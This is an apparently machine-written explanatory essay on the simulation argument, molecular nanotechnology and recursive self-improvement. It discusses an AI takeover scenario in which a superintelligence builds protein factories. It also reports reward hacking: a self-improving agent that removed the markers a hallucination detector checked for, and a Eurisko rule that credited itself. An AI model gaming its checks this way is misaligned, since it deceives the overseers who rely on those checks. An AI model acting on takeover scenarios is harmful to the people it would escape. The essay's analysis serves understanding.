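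The argument needs a further step to get from the fraction of people who are simulated to what you should believe about yourself. *The Simulation Argument* (Bostrom, 2009) treats this step as a separate claim. Bostrom's original paper compares being simulated to carrying a genetic sequence that has no noticeable effects. If 30% of people carry the sequence and you have no other information, you should think there is a 30% chance that you carry it. Similarly, if 99% of people with experiences like yours are simulated, and you can't observe any difference between simulated and unsimulated people, you should be 99% confident that you are simulated.

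In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom writes that the argument shows only that at least one of the three possibilities holds, not which one. Popular accounts often misreport it as showing that we probably live in a simulation. The 2003 paper suggests dividing one's belief roughly evenly among the three. The argument does rule out believing both that our descendants will probably run huge numbers of these simulations and that we are certainly not in one.

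In 2011 Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki reported a mistake in the original argument. The formula assumes that civilisations that run simulations have about as many people in their real histories as those that don't. Suppose that 99 civilisations have 10¹⁵ people each and run no simulations, while one has 10¹¹ people and simulates its history 100 times. There are then 100 real histories and 100 simulated ones, so the formula gives 50% as the share of people who are simulated, but the correct share is only about one in 10,000. Bostrom and Kulczycki proposed two ways to repair the argument with modest extra assumptions.

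Bostrom describes the first statement in terms of extinction, but the formula requires only that almost no civilisation reaches the necessary level of technology. If simulating minds turned out to be too hard for anyone, we would not be simulated, even if no civilisation went extinct. The slow progress with the worm is slight evidence that it is too hard, but that work covers only forty years, and Bostrom's argument sets no time limit.

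### The cost of simulating history

Bostrom estimated the computing needed to simulate everyone who has ever lived. He assumed 100 billion people, 50 years each, and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second for each brain, and gave a total of 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. The product is actually about ten times larger, which makes no difference to his argument. He estimated that a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² operations per second. By his figures, it could simulate all of human mental history in one second using less than a millionth of its computing power.

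These numbers are far below the ultimate limit on computing speed, which the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000. Under quantum mechanics, a system with energy E can change from one distinguishable state to another at most 4E/h times per second, where h is Planck's constant. A kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, by E = mc², so it can perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Bostrom's planet would run about 3 × 10³³ times slower per kilogram. But Lloyd's limit has little to do with what anyone could build, since a computer that used all of its mass as energy would resemble a thermonuclear explosion.

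Heat is a more serious problem. By Landauer's principle, erasing 10⁴² bits per second at room temperature would release at least 3 × 10²¹ watts of heat, about 17,000 times the power the Earth receives from the Sun. A planet-sized computer would have to run much colder, use a design that rarely erases bits, or run more slowly.

The argument doesn't depend on hardware that fast, though. Today's AI chips perform roughly 10¹² operations per joule, so 10³⁶ operations would take about 10²⁴ joules. Humanity would take about 1,600 years to use that much energy at its present rate, but the Sun emits that much in about three milliseconds. If Bostrom's estimate for the brain is about right, a civilisation that captured most of its star's light could run a great many simulated histories even with present-day chips.

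The estimate covers little beyond the simulated people, because Bostrom thought the program could leave out most of the physical world and fill in details only when someone looked. Distant galaxies could be simulated very roughly, and the inside of the Earth could be left out until someone drilled into it. If a simulated scientist noticed an inconsistency, the program could edit the scientist's memory.

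In 2025 the astrophysicist Franco Vazza used known links between information and energy to estimate the energy and power needed to simulate the whole visible universe, the Earth alone, and a low-resolution Earth just detailed enough to agree with observations of high-energy neutrinos. He argued that even the last would need an impossibly large amount of power, and concluded that a universe with the same physics as ours could not be simulating us.

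This is a strong objection to the idea that somebody is simulating our physics in full. It is weaker against Bostrom, whose simulation would produce plausible readings on neutrino detectors without simulating the neutrinos. Faking the readings would still take computation, because the program would have to keep billions of people's observations consistent and produce the right answers on every computer they use. If the simulated people started running ancestor simulations of their own, the computation required would rise sharply, and Bostrom suggested that whoever was running the original simulation might then switch it off.

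Another possible reply to Vazza is that the simulators might live in a universe with different physics, where computing takes fewer resources. That is true, but it fits poorly with the original argument, which uses the physics we observe to estimate the resources that simulations need. Bostrom's defence is that if we are not simulated, our physics is real and his estimates are reasonable, and if we are, the third statement is already true.

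### Whether simulated people would be conscious

An emulated fly is useful to biologists whether or not it is conscious, and Sandberg and Bostrom list consciousness separately from the behaviour an emulation should reproduce. But the simulation argument depends on simulated people being conscious. You know that you are conscious, so if simulated people aren't, you are not one of them, however many there are.

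Bostrom assumes that a mind can run on silicon as well as on neurons if the program has the right structure. In one argument for this, a surgeon replaces your neurons one at a time with chips that send the same signals. Your behaviour never changes, and you go on saying that you feel fine. It would be strange if your experiences faded during the operation and you never noticed.

Opponents answer that simulating a brain need not produce consciousness, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet. According to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on a system's physical cause-and-effect structure. Its supporters conclude that an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness even if it simulated a brain perfectly. Many neuroscientists reject the theory, and researchers haven't agreed on a test that could settle the matter.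 Someone who gives a 50% probability to Bostrom's assumption that a simulated brain would be conscious should be at most 50% confident that we are simulated, however many simulations of people are run.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Also in 2025, the physicists Mir Faizal, Lawrence Krauss and two colleagues argued that mathematics rules out a simulated universe. Gödel proved that if a set of axioms is consistent, rich enough for arithmetic, and can be listed by a program, then some true statements can't be proved from it. Faizal and his colleagues reasoned that a final theory of physics would be such a set of axioms, so no algorithm could derive every fact about the universe. Since a simulation is an algorithm, they concluded that the universe can't be a simulation.

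The weak step is the inference from what a program can't prove to what it can't simulate. In Conway's Game of Life, no program can decide for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out. Yet a laptop can run the game perfectly, because it only has to compute each step from the one before. A simulated universe could likewise contain patterns whose distant future no person or computer can predict, including the computer running the simulation.

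The argument would work only if someone found a physical process whose behaviour no program can reproduce, such as a device that reliably answers questions no algorithm can answer. Physicists have proved that some questions about materials are undecidable, but those proofs concern idealised, infinitely large materials, and laboratory samples are finite. Even if such a process existed, it would rule out only an exact simulation of physics. Bostrom's simulators would need to reproduce only what people notice, and people have only ever checked finitely many answers.

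## Molecular nanotechnology

Living cells are full of machines a few billionths of a metre across. In 1981 the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could design machines on the same scale that could eventually build a huge range of products molecule by molecule. Chemists and physicists have debated this ever since, and writers on AI risk have used it to illustrate what a superintelligence could do. For most of that time both sides relied on analogies and calculations, but in 2025 and 2026 a company in Ottawa began to supply experimental evidence.

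### Drexler's proposal

Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid and rely on heat to knock them together until some meet at the right angle. Drexler wanted a machine to hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot, so that its position would determine which bond formed. This method is called mechanosynthesis.

Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, described a route to it with three stages:

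1. Learn to design proteins that fold into chosen shapes.
2. Assemble these proteins into machines that can hold and position molecules in water.
3. Use those machines to build a second generation from stiff, densely bonded material, which could work in a vacuum or at extreme temperatures and handle chemicals that water would destroy.

At the time, nobody could predict how a natural protein folds. Drexler replied that engineers didn't need to, because they need only some proteins that fold predictably, while scientists want to understand every natural one. There are about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences of 1,000 amino acids, so even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, engineers would have 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from.

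This shows that good designs probably exist, but not how to find them. An engineer who picked sequences at random would need about 10⁷⁰⁰ attempts. Drexler expected knowledge of chemistry to narrow the search, and he was right that design could come before prediction. In 2003 Brian Kuhlman, David Baker and their colleagues made Top7, a protein with a fold unknown in nature. AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind program that accurately predicts the shapes of most natural proteins, came 17 years later.

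In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Drexler called his machines assemblers. In *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*, the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes his definition of assemblers as devices that "will be able to bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern". Some assemblers would build more assemblers. If each one copied itself every day, one would become a billion in a month. *Nanosystems*, his 1992 technical book, contains designs and calculations for gears, bearings, conveyor belts and robot arms, all made of diamond-like material. Drexler later put more emphasis on desktop factories than on microscopic machines that copy themselves.

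### What a ribosome shows

The best evidence for Drexler's proposal is the ribosome, the machine that makes proteins in every cell. It reads a copy of a gene and joins amino acids in the order the gene specifies, at up to about 20 per second in bacteria. A bacterium can copy itself, ribosomes included, in about 20 minutes. So programmable molecular machines and molecular systems that reproduce already exist.

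Cells also contain many of the parts an engineer would want. Drexler's 1981 paper lists natural counterparts for cables, pumps, clamps and motors, such as the rotary motor that turns a bacterium's tail. Some cells copy DNA with about one error in 10¹¹ letters because they detect and correct copying mistakes.

A ribosome is very different from a diamond-like arm in a vacuum. It performs essentially one reaction over and over, and the product is a flexible chain that folds up by itself. Amino acids drift in on carrier molecules, pushed around by heat, and the ribosome keeps the ones that match the next instruction. It also needs water to hold its shape. The ribosome's existence therefore doesn't show that a stiff arm could place carbon atoms on a crystal, let alone build another stiff arm.

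Drexler argued that a sceptic had to deny at least one of three claims: that people could design proteins, that proteins could form complex machines, or that protein machines could build machines out of other materials. Protein engineers have since established the first claim, and cells are excellent evidence for the second. For the third, he noted that chemists already make many stiff, highly strained molecules in solution, and reasoned that a machine could direct similar reactions to chosen places. This inference is sensible, but no natural example supports it.

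He also considered the objection that if stiff molecular machines were possible and useful, organisms would already have them. He replied that by that logic, neurons would carry signals faster than wires. Evolution can produce only what can arise in small steps. This is a good answer, but it also means that we can't use the argument from cells to judge whether machines evolution never made would work.

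### Calculations for a stiff arm

For the stiff machinery, the case rests on calculation. Heat makes everything vibrate, so an arm has to be stiff enough to keep its tip on the intended atom. If the arm acts like a spring, the typical size σ of the vibration in one direction is given by

σ² = k_B T / k

where T is the absolute temperature, k_B is Boltzmann's constant and k is the stiffness, meaning the force needed per metre of displacement. At room temperature the results are as follows. For comparison, two bonded carbon atoms in diamond are 0.154 nanometres apart.

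| Stiffness (newtons per metre) | Typical vibration | Chance of being over 0.1 nanometres out on a given side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 0.013 nanometres | About 4 in 10¹⁵ |
| 2.5 | 0.041 nanometres | About 0.7% |
| 0.25 | 0.13 nanometres | About 22% |

Drexler's arm was about as stiff as the one in the top row. *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, a 1999 book by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, describes an arm of this kind with about 4 million atoms. According to the book, if the arm had to attach a fragment to one of two carbon atoms joined by a double bond, it would hit the wrong one only about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. An arm ten times softer would be more than a trillion times as likely to miss, which explains why Drexler wanted to move on from proteins.

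The formula is standard physics, and few critics have disputed it. But it only predicts how accurately an arm could position a molecule once built. It doesn't show how to build the first arm, and the wrong bond could still form or break even if the molecule were in exactly the right place.

### The debate with Smalley

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, attacked the proposal on this point. He told Pescovitz in *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* in 1997 that a reaction depends on 10 or 20 nearby atoms. Each can move in three directions, so a builder would have to control up to 60 motions.

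Smalley developed this into two objections in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, 2001). The first, which he called the fat fingers problem, was that a robot would need many tiny fingers to control every atom near the reaction, and fingers made of atoms wouldn't all fit into a space a nanometre across. The second, the sticky fingers problem, was that an atom would bond to the finger holding it and often couldn't be released in the right place. He thought both problems were fundamental and said such robots would never arrive.

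The two men debated this in letters that Baum (2003) published in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed fingers of this kind, and that enzymes and ribosomes work without them. His machines would position whole molecules, whose atoms are already held in place by their bonds to one another.

Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But he said that enzymes work only in water, and that water-based machinery can't make silicon crystals, steel or most other materials of modern technology. He asked Drexler to explain the chemistry of any alternative that worked without water. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes, and that conveyors would bring the molecules together in a controlled environment. If a reaction gave the wrong product, he said, engineers would choose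 different molecules, different positions or a different target. Smalley replied that very few reactions might work reliably this way.

Smalley's claim about water was too strong. In the 1980s, Alexander Klibanov and colleagues had shown that some enzymes work in organic solvents with hardly any water. Some atoms can also be placed mechanically without fingers. In the same year as the letters, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Japan used a microscope tip to pull a chosen silicon atom out of a surface and put one back, by mechanical force alone.

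But Smalley was right to ask for the chemistry. His "very short list" objection was better than his "fingers" objection because it concerned how many different reactions would work. A general argument that positional chemistry is possible doesn't settle that number. Drexler replied that engineers could choose other reactions, but this assumed there were enough good ones.

### Soft machines and the 2006 review

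The physicist Richard Jones accepted much more of Drexler's case and still doubted the plan. In Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology*, he recounts Drexler's argument that biology does well with unpromising soft materials and a haphazard design process, so engineers with better materials should be able to do much better. Jones thought this misjudged the materials. In water, molecules constantly bombard nanoscale objects, and surfaces tend to stick together. Cells exploit these conditions, with parts that drift until they meet, stick together where their surfaces match, and move by changing shape.

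Gears and bearings need close tolerances, which are hard to keep when everything shakes. Jones didn't think rigid machines would break any physical law, but he feared that their supporters underestimated such problems. According to Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use*, his view is that rigid machinery is at least theoretically feasible but isn't a practical path to advanced nanotechnology.

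One reply, in *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, is that scanning microscopes have positioned their tips with atomic precision at room temperature for decades. This shows that heat doesn't make atomic precision impossible. However, a microscope's tip is attached to a large, rigid instrument, so an arm 100 nanometres long might still not be steady enough.

The US Congress had meanwhile asked for an independent assessment. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) concluded that people could calculate the speed, error rate and efficiency of such manufacturing in theory, but that nobody could reliably predict what engineers would eventually achieve or which research would lead to it. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations connected to the theory. Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation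 toward molecular manufacturing* welcomed this recommendation and noted that the report described the theoretical studies as "visionary engineering analysis".

That was a fair verdict in 2006. The committee had no proof that the technology was impossible and no demonstration of the key step, so it declined to base a forecast on the calculations.

### Nanotechnology in arguments about AI risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long used molecular nanotechnology to argue that a superintelligence wouldn't need human industry to become powerful. His 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* describes an AI that designs proteins, has a commercial laboratory make them, and uses them to form a simple factory that builds more advanced machinery. The scenario essentially follows Drexler's three-stage route, but with a much more capable designer.

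Yudkowsky presents nanotechnology as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. He says that the physical capabilities analyzed in detail in *Nanosystems* are already enough for his conclusion, and he expects a superintelligence to find something better. But the analysis puts a lower bound on the performance that physics allows. For this to be a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, the superintelligence would have to be able to reach that technology with the time and equipment it had, and *Nanosystems* doesn't establish that.

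In 2023 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal investigated how far research on diamond-like machinery had progressed. Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle had led the Nanofactory Collaboration since the early 2000s. They planned to demonstrate the basic reactions, then complex structures, then many operations in parallel, all by 2023, and to have commercial factories by 2030. Almost everything titotal could find from the project was theory or simulation.

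A typical study simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. Pressing the tool down formed the new bonds easily, but the carbon tended to come away with the tool when it was pulled back, because that state had a lower energy than leaving the carbon on the diamond. In the simulations, a germanium version of the tool failed to leave the carbon behind four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. In a later simulation by the project, the germanium tool succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe. Two of the tools could also stick to each other if they touched. Both problems are very close to what Smalley had meant by sticky fingers.

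The project's one experimental group, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and obtained only a few blurry images. Diamond surfaces are difficult to prepare, and restoring a damaged microscope tip meant moving it to a metal sample and back. The group switched to silicon and had more success. Little in the simulations had indicated that imaging the surface would be so difficult.

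titotal guessed that at the rate of research in 2023, factories like Drexler's would take at least 60 years, if they ever came. AI would help with theory, but people would still have to order parts, prepare samples and work out why the last experiment had failed. That estimate covered only the following decade or so and assumed no sudden explosion in AI's abilities. The mathematics AI did in 2026 suggests that it underrated the help with theory. The point about laboratory work has held up better.

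### Designing without repeated experiments

Much of the disagreement is about whether a sufficiently intelligent designer could get such machines right with few or no experiments. Yudkowsky cites protein folding, which critics used to tell him even a superintelligence might be unable to solve without impossibly large computers. AlphaFold 2 then largely solved it on ordinary hardware.

AlphaFold 2's success is a good example of a worst-case worry that turned out not to matter. But AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century. It shows that an AI can extract far more from past experiments than people can, not that an AI can do without them. There is no comparable collection of results about placing atoms by machine.

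The alternative is to calculate the results from quantum mechanics. Exact calculations become too large to carry out as the number of particles grows, so chemists use approximations, which can be wrong by enough to matter when two bonds have nearly the same strength. A designer could use only reactions whose outcome is clear under any reasonable approximation, just as Drexler proposed to use only proteins that fold predictably. Nobody knows whether enough such reactions exist to build a factory, which is the same question Smalley raised.

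A designer with good theory could also run experiments faster and learn more from each one. The work could therefore plausibly require anything from a handful of experiments to many years of them, and whether people would notice it in time could depend on how many are needed.

Some people reply that none of this matters, because the argument that AI is dangerous doesn't depend on nanotechnology. A superintelligence might instead gain power through persuasion, computer hacking, ordinary factories or biology. titotal agreed that the investigation didn't refute AI risk as a whole. Others felt that people who have repeatedly offered one mechanism as their main example should lower their confidence at least a little if it turns out not to work.

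Ruling out nanotechnology should lower the estimated chance that an AI could gain power, but by less if the AI has many other routes. Suppose an AI has ten independent routes to power, each with a 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 89%, and ruling one out reduces that to 87%. With only two routes, ruling one out reduces it from 36% to 20%. The reduction should be larger if people chose nanotechnology as an example because they thought it was the clearest case, since their judgement about the remaining routes then deserves less trust too.

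### Carbon on silicon

titotal had described the field as fairly dead, but Freitas and Merkle were still working on it with a company, CBN Nano Technologies. It tried to solve a problem that had troubled earlier experiments. A scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp needle just above a surface and measures the tiny electric current that leaks across the gap. To use the needle as a tool, you need to know which atoms are at its end, and these are hard to determine and can change during the work.

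Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, reversed the arrangement. The moving part ends in a flat silicon crystal, and identical three-legged molecules stand on the surface below. As the crystal passes over a molecule, the molecule acts as the needle and produces an image of the crystal. The molecule can also react with the crystal, so building takes place on the moving part. In their first test, the team removed a chosen hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 attempts.

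Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the method to add atoms. They worked in a vacuum at 4 kelvin, or −269 °C, and placed each pair of carbon atoms as follows:

1. They used electrical pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms from the crystal, which left two reactive sites.
2. They chose a molecule below and stripped off the iodine atom that protected its carbon pair.
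3. They lined the molecule up with the two sites, turned the voltage off, and brought the surfaces together, going 50 trillionths of a metre deeper on each attempt.
4. When a bond formed and the surfaces moved apart, the carbon pair usually broke away from the molecule and stayed on the crystal, where it tipped over and bonded to the second site.
5. They checked the result with a fresh molecule.

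The team placed nine pairs in the shape of an X. They also added a second pair to one already in place, which made a chain of four carbon atoms. Their most complicated sequence produced two such chains side by side:

| Step | Successes | Yield | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Place one carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89 to 96% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91 to 99% |
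| Extend one pair into a four-atom chain | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81 to 97% |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68 to 93% |

In nine of the 24 failures, the molecule took a hydrogen atom from the crystal instead of depositing its carbon. Eleven others had no identifiable cause. The team inferred what they had made by comparing the images with simulations. For the four-atom chain, the simulated image has a feature that the real one lacks, which the team attributed to limited resolution.

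In the companion study *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the same molecule on bare silicon without prepared sites. The molecule left its carbon pair on the surface in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then shortened the molecule's legs and replaced its central germanium atom with carbon to strengthen the bond that had been breaking. The new molecule removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin.

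These results are mixed evidence on whether designers can do without experiments. The redesign worked as the chemists' reasoning predicted. But for the carbon-placing reaction, simple estimates of bond strength were 5.200 electronvolts for the bond that had to break and 5.139 for the one that had to hold. On those figures alone, the carbon should have been slightly more likely to go back with the molecule, but it stayed put more than nine times out of ten. A designer who relied on the simple estimates might have rejected a reaction that works, although a fuller simulation of the whole movement did predict the right outcome.

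The results also settle part of the argument with Smalley. *Mechanosynthesis*, an article in a newsletter for supporters of cryonics (who hope that nanotechnology will one day repair frozen bodies), concludes that in these limited systems fat and sticky fingers were design problems, not fundamental barriers. That seems right, even if cryonics supporters have an interest in saying so. The team set up the sites so that the carbon pair would fall into the right place by itself, and didn't control the motion of every nearby atom. The molecule released the pair without any enzyme or water.

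Smalley's list of reactions is still short. The company has shown that it can remove hydrogen, remove silicon, attach carbon to silicon and attach carbon to carbon. Its data are private, and all of these results come from its own laboratories.

### From eight atoms to a factory

Yields above 90% are impressive for a new kind of chemistry, but errors add up quickly. If every step must work and nobody can correct a mistake, the chance of completing n steps is the yield multiplied by itself n times. The four steps in the table together succeed about 70% of the time. For longer sequences, the chances look like this:

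| Yield per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 93% | 48% | 0.07% | About 3 in 10³² |
| 97% | 74% | 5% | About 6 in 10¹⁴ |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The yields are also uncertain. The 97% figure comes from only 73 attempts, and its confidence interval runs from 91% to 99%. Across that interval, the chance that 100 steps in a row all succeed ranges from 0.008% to 37%. Even the silicon removals, which succeeded in all 100 attempts, are compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%.

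Error correction could change these figures greatly. Drexler pointed out in 1981 that if a machine inspects its work and replaces faulty parts, the final error rate is roughly the original error rate times the share of errors that inspection misses. If 3% of steps fail and inspection catches 99% of the failures, only 0.03% of steps end in an error, and a sequence of 100 steps succeeds 97% of the time.

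The inverted microscope already does the inspecting. Repair is harder because it needs a reliable way to undo each kind of mistake. Blue and colleagues made one repair by removing a silicon atom that an earlier step had left loose on the surface. Nobody has shown how to remove a carbon chain that attached in the wrong place and then retry the step.

A robot arm like the one in Freitas's book has about 4 million atoms, so building one by adding carbon atoms in pairs would take 2 million steps. Without error correction, an even chance of finishing would require an error rate of about one in 3 million steps. At one step a minute, day and night, the work would take nearly four years. It would produce one arm, with no motor, power supply or computer to control it, and that arm would still have to be able to build another.

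The present equipment can't copy any part of itself. Chemists make the molecular tools by ordinary methods, and the team uses each tool to place one carbon pair before switching to a new one. The microscope is also billions of times larger than what it builds. Smalley told Pescovitz that the promise of endless abundance depends on assemblers a thousandth of a millimetre across, since billions of those would fit in a coffee cup. If each assembler were a centimetre across and placed one atom at a time, making anything would take years.

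So the experiments should greatly raise the confidence of anyone who thought mechanical chemistry was impossible. Someone who already accepted it but doubted that it would lead to a factory has less reason to change their mind. The company reported the first four-atom carbon chain only about five months after it reported the first demonstration of hydrogen removal, but the factory would need millions of times as many steps, much lower error rates and machinery that nobody has begun to build.

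### Protein design

The first stage of Drexler's 1981 route has gone much better. Researchers now routinely design proteins that don't exist in nature, and AI has made this far easier. In 2023 Baker's laboratory reported that about 19% of the proteins it had designed with RFdiffusion, an AI system, attached to their intended targets. Earlier methods often required testing thousands of designs to find one that worked.

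In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could also do this kind of design. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets, although specialised biology models helped supply sequences and select candidates. According to UA.News, about 11% of the designs bound their targets. The targets differed from those in Baker's study, so the two percentages don't show which system is better.

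The 11% success rate for protein designs is far more useful than the 93% rate for carbon pairs, because a failed design uses up one test and doesn't damage the others. If each design has an independent 11% chance of working, 30 designs give a 97% chance of at least one success. Bacteria can then make as many copies of the successful protein as anyone wants. In mechanosynthesis, a failed step can ruin the object under construction, and the next object has to go through all the same steps.

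Designing proteins that bind to a target is still far from designing proteins that build things. A protein machine of the kind Drexler described would also have to move, hold a molecule in a chosen position and make it react. Designers have achieved parts of this separately. They have made new enzymes for particular reactions, and in 2022 Alexis Courbet and colleagues in Baker's laboratory made protein rotors that fit around protein axles. The rotors have no motor, so they turn at random as heat jostles them.

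Chemists have also built a simple artificial counterpart to the ribosome. In 2013 David Leigh's group described a ring-shaped molecule that moves along a thread, picks up amino acids in order and joins them. It took about 12 hours to make each link, while a ribosome makes up to 20 a second.

Jones would probably say this is the right direction and engineers should stay with soft, water-based machines. Engineers already have working examples to copy, and living cells can do the manufacturing. The drawback, as Smalley said, is that such machines can't make most of the materials modern technology uses. Drexler's answer was that protein machines would build the first stiff machines. In the 45 years since he proposed this, no one has made a protein machine that can build a stiff one, and the company that has come closest to mechanosynthesis began with silicon and a microscope instead.

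## Recursive self-improvement

Drexler imagined machines that could copy themselves, but each copy would be no better than the original. In a 1965 paper, the statistician I. J. Good imagined machines that would design better ones. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one, and so on. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that one would be built in the twentieth century.

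People now call this process recursive self-improvement. Good's argument runs together three claims:

1. AI can improve AI.
2. The improvements feed on themselves, because a better AI is also better at improving AI.
3. The process accelerates, so each improvement of a given size takes less time than the last.

The first claim is easy to establish, because programs can edit programs. An optimising compiler, for example, turns source code into a fast program. If you give it its own source code, it produces a faster version of itself. But the new compiler makes exactly the same translations as the old one, so repeating the process gains nothing, and the second claim fails.

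Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko went slightly further in the early 1980s. It worked by rules of thumb and could revise them, including its rules for making new rules. Lenat used it to help him win a national tournament of a space-battle game two years running. But one rule earned a high rating by adding its own name to the list of creators of other successful rules. Lenat had to remove bad rules by hand, and the improvements dwindled.

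The third claim can fail even when the second is true. Suppose each generation of AI does research twice as fast as the one before, but each improvement takes three times as much research as the last. Each generation then takes one and a half times as long to arrive, so progress slows down even though every improvement helps with the next one. The third claim therefore depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find, which someone has to measure.

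### From proof to testing

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites. Its axioms describe its hardware, its surroundings, its initial code and the reward it is supposed to maximise. While the program works, another part of it searches for proofs. The machine adopts a rewrite only when it has proved that switching now will bring more expected reward than continuing to search. Continuing to search might turn up a better rewrite, so the proof must also show that waiting for one would not be better. Schmidhuber called these rewrites globally optimal.

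The guarantee is of little practical use because hardly any useful improvement comes with a proof. Someone who invents a new way to train language models can't derive from axioms that it will work, since that depends on patterns in human writing that nobody can fully describe. The machine would have to turn down almost every advance that AI researchers have made. The proofs are also only as reliable as the axioms about the machine's surroundings, and searching for them is slow, as it is in Hutter's bounded version of AIXI. Schmidhuber acknowledged that the machine must ignore improvements whose value it can't prove. (Whether logic stops a program from certifying its own successors at all is a separate dispute.)

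*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) comments that a feasible implementation remained elusive until powerful language-model agents came along. What the agents made feasible was a version without the proofs. Jenny Zhang and colleagues described it in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). It starts with one simple programming agent, which consists of a language model plus code that gives the model tools and instructions. It then repeats these steps:

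1. Choose an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. Have that agent study a record of its failures and edit its own code.
3. Test the new agent on programming problems.
4. Add it to the archive if it still works, and discard it otherwise.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of problems from SWE-bench, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test that uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and had learned to try a problem several times and pick the best attempt.

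The agents' language model never changed, and neither did the procedure for choosing parents and keeping the archive. The system therefore improved only a thin layer of code around a model that a company had trained at far greater expense. Still, earlier changes had produced the agents that wrote the later ones. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent write all the changes instead, the results were worse, which is modest evidence for the second claim.

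A system can also pass a test without fixing the fault the test is meant to detect, a problem Lenat would have recognised. The team asked the system to fix a fault in which agents claimed to have used a tool when they hadn't. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the team's detector looked for. Requiring proof wouldn't have prevented this, because a Gödel machine with the detector's score as its goal might have proved that removing the markers would raise the score.

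A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, rates an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this as an attempt to get closer to Schmidhuber's ideal. The designers had noticed that an agent's own score poorly predicted how good its descendants would become. Skill at programming evidently differs from skill at producing better programmers, so rising test scores alone are weak evidence that each improvement helps produce the next.

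### A growth model

A simple model shows what the third claim requires. Let r be the number of times software performance doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the research anyone has done so far. A doubling of performance usually means getting the same results from half the computing power. If S is performance and R is cumulative effort, then

S is proportional to Rʳ

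Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that doubling the software's performance doubles the amount of research it does per day. To double S, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. But the AI is working twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much research, and 1.78 divided by 2 is 0.89, so progress accelerates. At r = 0.7, it takes 2.69 times as much research, the factor is 1.35, and progress slows. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

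| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 2.83 times as long | About 9,000 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 27 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 3.1 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times as long | 1.3 years |

When r is above 1, the doubling times shrink so quickly that their total is finite. At r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings take about nine times as long as the first. If the first takes six months, performance becomes infinite in less than five years.

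That can't happen, so the model must fail at some point. Any task takes at least some computation, so r has to fall as software approaches the most efficient possible design. Nobody knows how far away that is. Time is also a limit, because at r = 1.2 the seventeenth doubling would take less than a month, and training a new frontier model can take longer than that. Developers could keep updating an existing model instead, but they would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

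The assumption that AI does all the research also matters. If people still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research can't go more than ten times as fast, however good the AI becomes at the rest.

The model can also underestimate progress because it holds computing power fixed. Companies keep buying chips, and AI could help design and manufacture better ones, so progress might accelerate even if r for software alone is below 1.

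### Estimates of r

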